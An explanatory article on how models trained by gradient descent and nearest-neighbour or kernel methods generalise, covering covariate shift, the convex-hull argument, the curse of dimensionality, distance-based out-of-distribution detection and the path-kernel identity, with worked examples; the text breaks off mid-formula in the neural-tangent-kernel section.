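# Gradient descent and nearest-neighbour interpolation: how models generalise from training data, and what they do on inputs far from it

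## Training data, loss and what it means to be outside the distribution

Machine learning fits a program to examples instead of having a programmer write the rules by hand. A developer collects inputs with their correct answers, and a training procedure adjusts a model until its outputs are close to those answers. The model then has to handle inputs that nobody collected, and how well it does on them is called generalisation.

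Nearest-neighbour prediction and gradient descent are two ways of using examples to answer new queries. Nearest-neighbour prediction stores the examples and answers a query using the labels of the most similar ones. Gradient descent, which is used to train nearly all neural networks, uses the examples to set the model's internal numbers, and the model then runs without the examples. Both methods usually do well on a query that resembles many examples. Their outputs are harder to predict when no example is close, and "close" has several meanings, so an example can be close in one sense and far in another.

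### Examples, loss and the gradient step

A training example pairs an input x with a label y, the answer the model should give for that input. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each input is a photograph represented as 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and the label is the photograph's class.

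The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels. For numerical labels, a common choice of loss is the mean squared error, which Middlebury College's *Minimizing Loss with Gradient Descent* defines as the average of (y − ŷ)² over the examples, where y is the label and ŷ is the prediction. Google's *Linear regression* defines gradient descent as an iterative process that finds the weights with the lowest loss. Each iteration finds a direction that reduces the loss and moves the weights a small step in that direction.

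A model with a single weight shows the whole procedure. Let the prediction be ŷ = wx, and let there be two training examples, x = 1 with label 2 and x = 3 with label 6. The loss is

L(w) = ½[(2 − w)² + (6 − 3w)²] = 5(w − 2)²

and its slope at any w is 10(w − 2). Start at w = 0. Both predictions are 0, the loss is 20 and the slope is −20, so raising w lowers the loss. The update rule subtracts the slope times a small step size, here 0.05, which gives w = 0 + 0.05 × 20 = 1. The loss drops to 5. The next step takes w to 1.5 and the loss to 1.25, and every further step halves the remaining distance to w = 2. The two examples do not pull equally hard: of the initial slope of −20, the example at x = 3 contributes −18.

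The trained weight also determines the model's output for every other x. At x = 100 the model returns 200, while a nearest-neighbour method would return 6, the label of the closest training example.

A neural network has millions or billions of weights, so the slope becomes a list with one entry per weight, called the gradient. The step is otherwise the same. For linear models the loss surface is bowl-shaped, so once training settles, as Google notes, it has found the lowest possible loss. The loss surface of a neural network is generally not a bowl, so training is not guaranteed to find the lowest loss.

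Large language models fit this scheme, and nobody has to write their labels. The input is the text so far, and the label is the next token, which is a word or part of one. Every position in a document therefore supplies a training example. The model outputs probabilities for the next token. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the prefix is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so it is about 0.82 if that token was "all" and about 1.11 if it was "the". To generate text, a program samples one token from these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again. The model answers questions by the same process. After a prompt asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a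 good model makes "Charles" likely, and then "Darwin".

### The training distribution and covariate shift

The training distribution describes how probable each kind of input is in the source of the training examples. The training loss is only an average over those examples. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, calls this average the empirical risk and treats it as an approximation to the risk, the expected loss over everything the source could produce. The approximation applies only to that source. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that is improbable under the training distribution, so being OOD is a matter of degree.

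Training data would be useless if inputs and correct answers could both change in any way afterwards. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme example in which the photographs stay the same but every cat suddenly counts as a dog and every dog as a cat, a change that no training set could reveal in advance. Most work therefore assumes a milder change. One such assumption is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs P(x) changes between training and use, but P(y | x), the distribution of answers for a given input, stays the same. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) credits this idea to Shimodaira. The textbook's example is a classifier that learns from photographs of cats and dogs and then has to sort cartoons, in which a cat still counts as a cat. Under concept shift, the correct answers themselves change. For example, the word for a soft drink varies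 across the United States, so the right answer can change when a model is used in a different part of the country.

*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) points out that covariate shift leaves the best possible classifier unchanged. Training may still fail to find that classifier, because the average loss weights errors by how common each kind of input was in the training data. The standard remedy is to weight each training example by the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in training. This works only for inputs that had some probability in training, since otherwise the ratio is infinite and there is no example to weight.

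The textbook describes a bad case its authors encountered at a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company compared patients' samples with samples from healthy university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet and many other factors unrelated to the disease. According to the textbook, conventional methods were unlikely to correct the problem.

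### What "far from the training data" can mean

The simplest way to define how far apart two inputs are is to compare their raw values. For two photographs, this means subtracting one from the other pixel by pixel and adding up the differences. A Stanford lecture by Li and colleagues shows that this distance is a poor measure of how similar images look. It compares a portrait with three altered copies, one partly covered, one tinted and one shifted by a single pixel. All three are equally far from the original, even though a viewer would hardly notice the shift and the covering hides part of the face.

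A query can also be far from the training data in the sense of being improbable under the training distribution. In high dimensions, such a query can still be close to the data by raw distance, and can even have the highest probability density. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) considers a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over images, centred on a uniformly grey one. The grey image has the highest density, but samples almost never look like it, because in d dimensions nearly all of them fall in a thin shell about √d standard deviations from the centre, or roughly 55 for images the size of CIFAR-10's. The shell has a far lower density at each point but vastly more volume, and the probability of a kind of input depends on both. The grey image is still closer to a typical sample than two typical samples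 are to each other, by a factor of about √2.

Trained models show a similar effect. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained several kinds of image-generating model on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to the animals and vehicles. A high likelihood is therefore weak evidence that an input resembles the training data.

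The remaining meaning is distance in the model's representation, the list of numbers by which an inner layer encodes an input. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. In the network's representation, the dogs largely overlapped with the cats, and a standard distance score separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. The network had not learned the features that tell a cat from a dog because it had never needed them to sort cats from trucks. Whether an input is new depends on the training distribution, but the representation is a better guide to the network's output, which for a dog will probably be "cat".

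A test can also look far removed from the training data and turn out to be easy. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) built more than 700 tests by withholding whole groups of materials, such as every compound containing a given element, and having models predict properties of the withheld group, mainly the energy of forming each compound. The models did well on most of the tests. To see why, the researchers mapped the models' representations and estimated how densely the training data filled the region around each test material. Earlier work had described the ability to make predictions for structures of five or more elements, after training on simpler ones, as an emergent ability of deep learning. On this map, 92% of those structures lay inside regions that the training data covered.

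When all oxygen compounds were withheld, by contrast, 87% of them fell outside the covered region, and the predictions explained almost none of the variation in their energy. For the rest, they explained over 90%. Adding more data of the same kind as the training set did not reliably help. With hydrogen withheld, the error on hydrogen compounds grew fivefold as the training set went from 10,000 to a million structures. The map is crude, since it reduces the representation to two dimensions and applies a fixed cut-off, and its density estimates track the errors only on average. Even so, it separated the easy tests from the hard ones much better than the chemical labels did.

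Coverage, which this map estimates, is how densely the training examples fill the region around a query in the representation the model uses. The definition has to specify the space because the same query can be well covered in the raw inputs and badly covered in a learned representation, or the reverse. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) develops a single theory of shift that applies to both spaces.

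### Two senses of interpolation

People often describe a model's behaviour on well-covered queries as interpolation, but the word has two unrelated uses.

In statistical learning theory, a model interpolates when it fits every training label exactly. *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024) uses the word this way and describes many statisticians' surprise that networks able to memorise their training data could still do well on new data. Infinite Faculty's *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* recounts the experiment that made this more puzzling, in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found that successful image networks could also fit entirely random labels.

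In the older, geometric sense, interpolation is prediction for a query inside the region that the examples enclose, and extrapolation is prediction for a query outside it. In the one-weight model, w = 2 fits both labels exactly, so it interpolates in the statistical sense. Predicting at x = 2 is interpolation in the geometric sense, because 2 lies between the examples at 1 and 3, and predicting at x = 100 is extrapolation. If training stops early, at w = 1.5, the model fits neither label, but x = 2 still lies between the examples. From here on, "interpolation" has the geometric sense unless the text mentions fitting every label. It also includes the looser case of predicting from examples that resemble the query.

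### The convex-hull argument

When each input consists of more than one number, the region the training examples enclose is usually defined as their convex hull, which is the set of all points you can reach by averaging the examples with non-negative weights that sum to one. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses this definition and argues that new inputs almost never fall inside the hull when the data has more than about 100 dimensions.

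A point lies outside the hull whenever it is further out in some direction than every training example. A line has only two directions, but a space with thousands of dimensions has so many that nearly every new point is the furthest out in at least one of them. The paper cites a theorem by Bárány and Füredi that quantifies this for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull tends to 1 if the number of examples exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if it stays below that threshold. The threshold is about 11 trillion examples for d = 100 and around 10^459 for d = 3,072.

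Balestriero and colleagues argue that the number of training examples needed depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. Photographs do not fill a ball evenly and may lie on a much simpler surface within the space of all pixel values, but even points along a single curve need exponentially many examples if the curve winds through many dimensions. They also tested an image network that encodes each picture as 512 numbers. Using 10 of those numbers, picked at random, they found that 90% of test images from ImageNet, a collection with about a million training photographs, lay inside the hull of the training set. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

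They concluded that successful models extrapolate all the time, so whether an input is inside or outside the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will do. *Extrapolation* is then a correct label under the definition, and *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) defends using it that way. But the hull fails as a test of coverage, because it puts an ordinary test photograph from the training distribution in the same class as an image of pure static. It also ignores how far outside a point is. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found every CIFAR-10 test image outside the hull, but on average by only 10% of the hull's diameter. A point can also be inside the hull with no training example near it. If a third example at x = 1,000 is added to the one-weight data, x = 500 becomes interpolation.

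Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, showed that whether a test image lies inside the convex hull of the training data also depends on the coordinates used. He trained small networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, then used a second network to compress the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer, in effect straightening out curves in the data. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the classification accuracy, and in that compressed space nearly all test images lay inside the hull.

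He then tested whether being inside the hull or being near a training example better predicted a correct classification. In a 16-number version of the space, about half the test images fell inside the hull, which made the comparison possible. Distance was clearly the better predictor. Images close to a training example were usually classified correctly even outside the hull, and accuracy fell with distance even within it. The pattern was less regular for the simplest networks on CIFAR-10, which performed poorly anyway.

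## How nearest-neighbour prediction behaves near and far from its data

Bonnasse-Gahot had to measure how a network's accuracy falls with distance from the training examples. Nearest-neighbour methods compute these distances to make a prediction, so a short formula gives their output for any query, near or far.

### Neighbours, smoothers and kernel machines

k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) prediction needs labelled examples, a way of measuring distance and a number k. Given a query x, it finds the k examples closest to x. For classification it returns the most common label among them, and for regression it returns the average of their labels. The same lookup works on text, and some language models retrieve stored passages close to the current one to help predict the next token.

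k-NN counts its k neighbours equally and ignores every other example. A kernel smoother uses all the examples but gives the distant ones less weight:

ŷ(x) = Σ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σ K(x, xᵢ)

Here K is a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²), whose width σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Dividing by the sum of the weights makes the output a weighted average of the labels, so it always lies between the smallest and largest label.

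A kernel machine also adds up similarity scores but leaves out the division. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, write it as

f(x) = b + Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where training chooses the coefficients αᵢ, which can be negative, and b is an optional constant. Support vector machines, a popular kind of classifier before deep learning, have this form. Far from all the examples every Gaussian score is close to zero, and only b remains.

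### Why neighbours work close to the data

Suppose there are two classes, and an input x belongs to class 1 with probability η. The best possible classifier picks the more likely class, so it errs with probability η or 1 − η, whichever is smaller. The Bayes error is the average of this probability over the training distribution. As the training set grows, a query's nearest neighbour gets closer to it, until the neighbour's label is in effect a second, independent draw with the same η. 1-NN errs when the two labels differ, which happens with probability 2η(1 − η), at most twice the best possible error.

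Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, in the limit of unlimited data, the error of 1-NN is at most twice the Bayes error. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) gives the slightly tighter bound 2R(1 − R), where R is the Bayes error. If 95% of the inputs at some point belong to one class, the best classifier is wrong 5% of the time there and 1-NN is wrong 9.5% of the time. With three neighbours the error falls to about 5.7%, because the vote picks the rarer class only when at least two of the three have that label.

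k-NN reaches the Bayes error itself if k grows without limit while k/n, the fraction of the n examples that it consults, shrinks to zero. A growing k averages out the noise in the labels, and a shrinking k/n keeps the neighbours close to the query. Statisticians call a method with this property consistent. These guarantees are averages over the training distribution, so they do not cover an out-of-distribution query.

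1-NN fits every training label exactly, including the wrong ones, while averaging over more neighbours smooths the labels and gives up the exact fit. Textbooks long treated exact fitting of noisy labels as a mistake. Belkin and colleagues showed that a neighbour rule can fit every label and still be consistent. Their rule takes a weighted average of the k nearest labels, with weights

wᵢ = (rₖ₊₁ / rᵢ)^δ

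where rᵢ is the distance from the query to its i-th neighbour and δ is a positive number less than half the dimension of the inputs. As the query approaches an example, that example's distance goes to zero and its weight goes to infinity, so the output becomes exactly its label. A little further away the other neighbours regain their influence and the noise averages out.

*Fitting Elephants* (Mitra, 2021) plots a version of this rule on 50 noisy points scattered around the line y = x. The fitted curve stays close to the line, except for a narrow spike at each point where it passes through the label. The exact fit increases the error on queries inside the spikes. The notebook *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* shows that if the labels have noise of variance σ², every exact-fitting method has an expected squared error of 2σ² on new labels at the training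 inputs. Half of this error comes from the noise in the new label and half from the noise in the training label, which the method reproduces. Exact-fitting methods differ between the training inputs, where the weighted rule predicts much better than 1-NN.

The spikes never disappear entirely. Belkin and colleagues prove that if the labels contain any noise, a large enough training set leaves a misclassified point arbitrarily close to every input, even though such points make up a vanishing share of the distribution. They suggest this may explain adversarial examples, which are inputs that have been changed slightly and deliberately so that a network misclassifies them.

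### The curse of dimensionality

How many examples count as enough depends on the dimension of the data. Averaging k noisy labels leaves a variance of about 1/k, which favours a large k. But the k closest examples fill a ball that holds a fraction k/n of the data, and in d dimensions the radius of that ball is about (k/n)^(1/d). Suppose that the correct answer changes by at most a constant times r^α over a distance r, where α = 1 means that its slope is bounded. Labels from across the ball then contribute a squared error of about (k/n)^(2α/d), which favours a small k. The best compromise is k ≈ n^(2α/(2α+d)), and the squared error, leaving aside the noise in the labels, falls as

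n^(−2α/(2α+d))

The exact-fitting rule achieves the fastest rate that any method can guarantee when it can assume only this degree of smoothness in the target. Mitra rearranges the formula to show that an error of ε takes about (1/ε)^(1 + d/2α) examples. For ε = 0.1 and α = 1, this comes to 32 examples in one dimension, a million in ten, 100 billion in twenty and 10^51 in a hundred. The formula leaves out constant factors, so these figures show how the requirement grows and are not actual sample sizes. Statisticians call this exponential growth in d the curse of dimensionality.

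A smoother target function weakens the curse of dimensionality but does not remove it. For a standard class of kernel smoothers, Bengio and colleagues give the number of examples needed in d dimensions as n₁^((4+d)/5), where n₁ is the number that suffices in one dimension. By this formula, a problem that needs 100 examples in one dimension needs about 400,000 in ten.

They also point out that the relevant dimension is that of the surface the data lie on. k-NN uses only distances between close neighbours, and on a smooth surface these are almost the same as distances along the surface. Mitra's formula would require about 10^1,537 examples for the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 photographs. Mitra argues that local averaging could still explain the success of large models on images if the effective dimension is around ten, since datasets with millions of labels are now routine. He assumes this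 dimension and does not measure it.

### A query far outside the data

The following example shows what each rule returns when the query is far from every training input. The training inputs are x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and their labels are y = x², which gives 0, 1, 4 and 9. The query is x = 10, and the correct answer is 100.

The closest example is x = 3, so 1-NN returns its label, 9. 2-NN averages the labels at 2 and 3 and returns 6.5. 4-NN averages all the labels and returns 3.5.

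At x = 10, the Gaussian smoother with width 1 gives every example a tiny weight. The example at x = 3 is 7 units away and has a weight of exp(−24.5), or about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The example at x = 2 is 8 units away and has a weight of exp(−32), which is about 1,800 times smaller. Dividing the weights by their sum preserves this ratio, so the example at x = 3 gets nearly all the weight and the output is 8.997.

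The kernel machine does not divide by the sum of the kernel values. With the same Gaussian kernel and b set to the mean label, 3.5, it fits all four labels exactly when its coefficients are about −4.2, 2.2, −5.4 and 8.6. At x = 10 the largest term is 8.6 × 2 × 10⁻¹¹, so the output is 3.5 to nine decimal places. With b = 0 the machine can also fit the four labels exactly, but at x = 10 it returns 0.

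The table compares these outputs with those for a query at x = 2.4, between two of the examples.

| Rule | Output at x = 2.4 (correct: 5.76) | Output at x = 10 (correct: 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1-NN | 4 | 9 |
| 2-NN | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 4-NN | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Gaussian smoother, width 1 | 5.29 | 9.00 |
| Gaussian kernel machine, width 1, b = 3.5 | 6.20 | 3.50 |

The outputs in the right-hand column stay the same when the query moves from 10 to 1,000. The labels increase by 1, then 3, then 5, but no rule in the table continues that trend. Mitra makes the same observation about the exact-fitting rule, whose curve goes flat beyond the last data point, and concludes that the rule "cannot extrapolate".

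At x = 10, all the rules return a typical answer, meaning one drawn from the labels they have seen, but the answer depends on the rule. A small k gives the label at the nearest edge of the data, and k equal to the number of examples gives the overall mean. Among Gaussian rules, normalised weights give the edge label and unnormalised weights give the constant b. In classification, the edge label becomes the class of the closest example, the mean becomes the majority class, and the constant becomes the class favoured by the sign of b.

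A wider kernel acts like a larger k. With a width of 10, the Gaussian smoother returns 3.82 at x = 10. The kernel's shape also affects how the output changes as the query moves away from the data. With Gaussian weights, the nearest example becomes more dominant. If the weights fall as the inverse square of distance, the output is 4.43 at x = 10 and 3.51 at x = 1,000. It tends to the overall mean because all four examples are almost equally distant from a faraway query.

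A query can also lie between examples and still be far from the data, because distance is relative to the kernel's width. With a width of 0.1, the point x = 2.5 is five widths from its closest examples, whose labels are 4 and 9. The correct answer there is 6.25, but the kernel machine returns its constant, 3.50. The smoother with the same width returns 6.5.

A prediction far from the data can even be a matter of convention. Belkin and colleagues also study a rule for two-class problems that divides the convex hull of the data into simplices (triangles, in two dimensions) and interpolates between the labels at the corners. They define the output as ½ for any query outside the hull. This choice hardly affects their error bounds because, for the shapes they consider, the share of the distribution outside the hull shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows.

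### Targets that change often over short distances

Rules based on similarity can also fail inside the range of the data. k-NN and Gaussian kernels assume that nearby inputs have similar answers, and Bengio and colleagues study the case where the answer changes often as the input varies.

According to a theorem about Gaussian kernel machines on a line, the output of a machine with k Gaussians of equal width can cross zero at most 2k times. A classifier that has to switch class 1,000 times along some straight line therefore needs at least 500 Gaussians, and so at least 500 training examples, because each Gaussian requires one. This holds even if the pattern is regular and easy to describe, like a sine wave.

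The number of examples 1-NN needs to reproduce a checkerboard grows quickly with dimension. It needs at least one in every square, because it labels an empty square using examples from other squares. A board with eight squares per side has 64 squares in two dimensions and more than a billion cells in ten. Bengio and colleagues prove a similar limit for a family of methods that spread labels through a graph of neighbouring points. These methods cannot produce more separate regions than they have labelled examples.

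Parity is the hardest case in the paper. The input is a string of d bits, and the label depends on whether the number of ones is even or odd, so flipping any bit changes the label. Even if the training set contains every 20-bit string except the query, k-NN answers wrongly for every k up to 20, because the 20 nearest examples each differ from the query in one bit and so have the opposite label. For kernel machines, the paper proves that parity takes at least 2^(d−1) Gaussians if they have equal widths and are centred on bit strings. For 20 bits this is 524,288, half of all possible strings.

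Bengio and colleagues expect similar difficulties in continuous problems, not just in a toy problem like parity, because parity extends to a smooth function of the sum of the inputs. They also note that d + 1 Gaussians can solve parity if they can be placed anywhere in the space. Parity is therefore not complicated in itself, and a learner that preferred functions with short descriptions could learn it from far fewer examples.

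The difficulty also depends on the representation. If a network encoded each 20-bit string by its number of ones, the roughly one million strings would map to just 21 points, and 1-NN would need only one example of each. The argument against local kernels therefore applies to measuring similarity in a fixed space that does not suit the task. It does not settle how well neighbour prediction works in a space learned in training.

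Detecting vulnerable code is a practical task of this kind, because a patch may change only a few tokens of a vulnerable function and yet reverse its label. Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, collected 8,065 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions and trained language models for code to tell them apart. The models were right 60–63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For one model, CodeBERT, the researchers ranked the patched functions by how much closer they were to vulnerable training examples than to patched ones in the model's representation. The false alarm rate rose from 9.4% in the lowest tenth of this ranking to 58.8% in the highest. The errors therefore tended to follow the neighbours' labels, but too loosely to predict individual false alarms well.

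### Distance as a warning signal

In the table above, 2-NN returns 6.5 at both x = 2.4 and x = 10, so the output alone can't be used to tell which query is far from the data. The distances can, since the closest example is 0.4 away from the first query and 7 away from the second. More generally, if the k-th nearest neighbour is far from a query, the training data are sparse there. The distance to that neighbour is therefore an estimate of coverage, and it can also be used with models that do not predict from neighbours.

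*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) uses this distance to detect images unlike an image network's training data. The method records each training image's representation in the network's second-to-last layer and scales that vector to length 1. It does the same for a new image, measures the distance to the k-th nearest training image and flags the new image if the distance exceeds a threshold. Setting the threshold requires no unfamiliar images, because it is the value at which 95% of familiar images pass.

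The test's error rate is the share of unfamiliar images that it wrongly accepts as familiar. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 in the usual way, this rate averaged 29% over five collections of unfamiliar images, against 38% for an older method based on distance to the average of each class. Training the network to pull images of the same class together in its representation lowered the test's error rate to 11%. On ImageNet, the same kind of training gave an average of 38%, ranging from 16% for texture images to 59% for photographs of places.

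The scaling step improved the ImageNet result by 61 percentage points. Without it, familiar images can lie further from one another than unfamiliar images do, because their lists tend to have greater geometric length.

*Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) lists the memory needed to store a representation of every training image as a limitation of such methods. But a sample may be enough. Sun and colleagues obtained almost the same result when they kept a random 1% of the ImageNet training images and reduced k from 1,000 to 10.

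Better representations have since improved the test with the same rule. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied neighbour distance to DINOv2, a large image network trained on unlabelled pictures. With ImageNet as the familiar data, an average of 29% of unfamiliar images passed the test across the four sources that Sun and colleagues had used, and 8.9% passed on two collections of images that closely resemble ImageNet's classes. Training the network further on ImageNet made the results worse on three of the four sources, possibly because it removed useful details, as with Li and colleagues' dogs and cats.

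The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a simple detector based on the angle between representations is highly effective with the LLaMA family of language models.

What counts as far still depends on the network that supplies the representation. Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared several networks, using CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. Instead of using neighbour distance, he estimated the density of the training data in each representation with a generative model. With DINOv2, the resulting score separated CIFAR-10 from photographs of other classes with an AUROC of 0.96, but for corrupted versions of familiar images it reached only 0.57, close to chance. ResNet-50, an older network, scored 0.77 for other classes and 0.98 for corrupted images. DINOv2's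 designers wanted its representation to change little when an image is blurred or noisy, so corrupted images stay close to clean ones.

Scale does not remove this dependence. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. Even with the largest DINOv2 model's representation, its AUROC on a difficult ImageNet test was more than five percentage points below perfect.

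Detecting an unfamiliar input is also a different task from predicting an error. In the software study, Ievtushenko and colleagues sorted the test functions by distance to the nearest training example in CodeBERT's representation. Accuracy was 83% in the closest tenth and 48% in the farthest, no better than guessing. Distance was a much weaker guide to individual errors, with an AUROC of 0.59. Functions from vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024, later than the training data, were the farthest away on average, but the model classified 57% of them correctly, compared with 52% of functions from software projects missing from the training data.

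The distance still gave information about accuracy that a model's own confidence did not. The researchers used distances from CodeBERT to sort the predictions of a separate, much larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder. From the closest tenth to the farthest, the larger model's accuracy fell from 68% to 54%, while its average confidence fell only from about 81% to 78%.

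## How gradient descent turns training examples into predictions

Gradient descent leaves only a set of weights, so it is not obvious how much any one training example contributed to a given prediction. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, Domingos (2020) derived a formula for that contribution. In this formula, the trained model's output is its initial output plus a weighted sum over the training examples, with more weight on examples similar to the query. Two inputs are similar in this sense if changing the weights affects the model's outputs for them in the same way, even if the inputs themselves are far apart.

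### The identity and its proof

Let f(x) be the model's output at an input x, here a single number. Its gradient ∇f(x) lists, for each weight, how fast f(x) changes as that weight increases. The training loss is an average over N examples,

L = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)

where ℓ is the loss on one example. Let ℓ′ₙ be the slope of that loss with respect to the output f(xₙ). For squared error the slope is 2(f(xₙ) − yₙ), which is negative when the output is too low.

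The proof assumes very small steps, so that the weights w follow a smooth path. Gradient descent moves them against the gradient of the loss:

dw/dt = −∇L

By the chain rule, the output at a query x changes at a rate of

df(x)/dt = ∇f(x) · dw/dt = −∇f(x) · ∇L

The loss depends on the weights only through the outputs at the training inputs, so the chain rule also gives

∇L = (1/N) Σ ℓ′ₙ ∇f(xₙ)

Substituting this into the previous line gives

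df(x)/dt = −(1/N) Σ Kₜ(x, xₙ) ℓ′ₙ, where Kₜ(x, xₙ) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(xₙ)

Kₜ is the gradient similarity of the two inputs at time t. Adding up these changes from the start of training to its end at time T gives the identity:

f_T(x) = f₀(x) − (1/N) Σ ∫₀ᵀ Kₜ(x, xₙ) ℓ′ₙ dt

If the gradients at the training example xₙ and the query x point in similar directions, a step that raises the output at xₙ also raises it at x. If they point in opposite directions, the same step lowers the output at x. If they are perpendicular, the example has no effect on the output at x at that step.

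The one-weight model ŷ = wx, with its examples at x = 1 and x = 3, provides a check. Its gradient at any input is the input itself, so the similarity of two inputs is their product. For the query x = 100, the similarities are 100 and 300. The integrals give contributions of 20 from the example at x = 1 and 180 from the one at x = 3, which sum to the correct output of 200. The similarity to both examples grows as the query moves away from them, whereas a Gaussian kernel's scores would shrink to zero.

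Domingos calls the total similarity over training the path kernel:

K_path(x, x′) = ∫₀ᵀ Kₜ(x, x′) dt

He then rewrites the identity as f_T(x) = f₀(x) + Σ aₙ K_path(x, xₙ), which looks like the formula for a kernel machine. The coefficient aₙ is a weighted average of −ℓ′ₙ over training, with more weight on moments when the query and the example were more similar. If the loss is an average, aₙ is also divided by N.

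### Directions that training never touches

Suppose a linear model has two weights, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, both starting at zero. The training set has one example, with input (1, 0) and label 2. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input, so each training step moves the weights along (1, 0). Training raises w₁ to 2 and leaves w₂ at 0.

The query (3, 5) has a similarity of 3 to the example, and the model returns 6. The query (0, 5) has a similarity of 0, and the model returns 0, the same as before training, because the gradient for w₂ was always zero. If w₂ had started at 0.7, the model would fit the example just as well but would return 3.5 for (0, 5) and 9.5 for (3, 5).

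A direction that training leaves unchanged need not correspond to a single weight. Suppose the example is instead (2, 1) with label 15. Gradient descent now changes both weights in the ratio 2 to 1, and training from zero ends at (6, 3). The query (1, −2) is perpendicular to the example, so the model still predicts 0 for it. In general, gradient descent on a linear model changes the weights only by sums of multiples of the training inputs, so any part of the weights that is perpendicular to all of those inputs keeps its initial value.

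This explains which solution gradient descent picks when many fit the data. Every pair (2, c) fits the example (1, 0), and training reached the shortest one, (2, 0). The same holds with more weights and more examples. Starting from zero, training ends at a fit w that is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Any other fit is w + v, where v is perpendicular to every training input, since otherwise it would change a fitted output. By Pythagoras, the squared length of w + v is |w|² + |v|², so w is the shortest fit, called the minimum-norm solution. From a different starting point, training ends at the fit closest to that point.

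The argument also applies to models that are linear in a fixed set of features computed from the input, with each input replaced by its list of features. *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions* (2022) shows that when such a model's weights start at zero, gradient descent converges to the kernel regression solution, a kernel machine whose coefficients are found by solving a set of linear equations.

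A neural network can have directions that training leaves unchanged too. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, trained a small network on the line y = 2x + 1 with inputs from 0 to 1.98. It had six hidden ReLU units, each of which outputs zero until x passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line. In one run all six thresholds started at 1, and in another the sixth started at 2. No training input activated that sixth unit, so its weights received no gradient. For x > 2 it switches on and adds its untrained initial slope to the output. The test loss stayed higher than in the first run.

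### Fixed similarity and learned similarity

For a linear model, the similarity of two inputs never changes, because the gradient of the output does not depend on the weights. In most networks the gradient does depend on the weights, so the similarity can change as they are trained. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, named this gradient similarity the neural tangent kernel (NTK) and studied how it behaves as the hidden layers become wider. At finite width, the NTK is random at the start, because the initial weights are random, and it varies during training. As the width goes to infinity, it converges to a fixed function of the two inputs that stays constant throughout training and depends only on the network's depth, its type of unit and the spread of its initial weights.

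This is because the change in the output is spread over many weights. Under the scaling that Jacot and colleagues use, a layer of n units can produce a given change in the output if each weight moves by only about 1/√n. With 10,000 units, that is about a hundredth of a typical initial weight, so the gradients hardly change. Under the scaling that practitioners normally use, however, the initial kernel diverges as the width grows, according to the survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022).

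With a fixed similarity K, the identity simplifies to

f_T(x) = f₀(x) + Σ αₙ K(x, xₙ)

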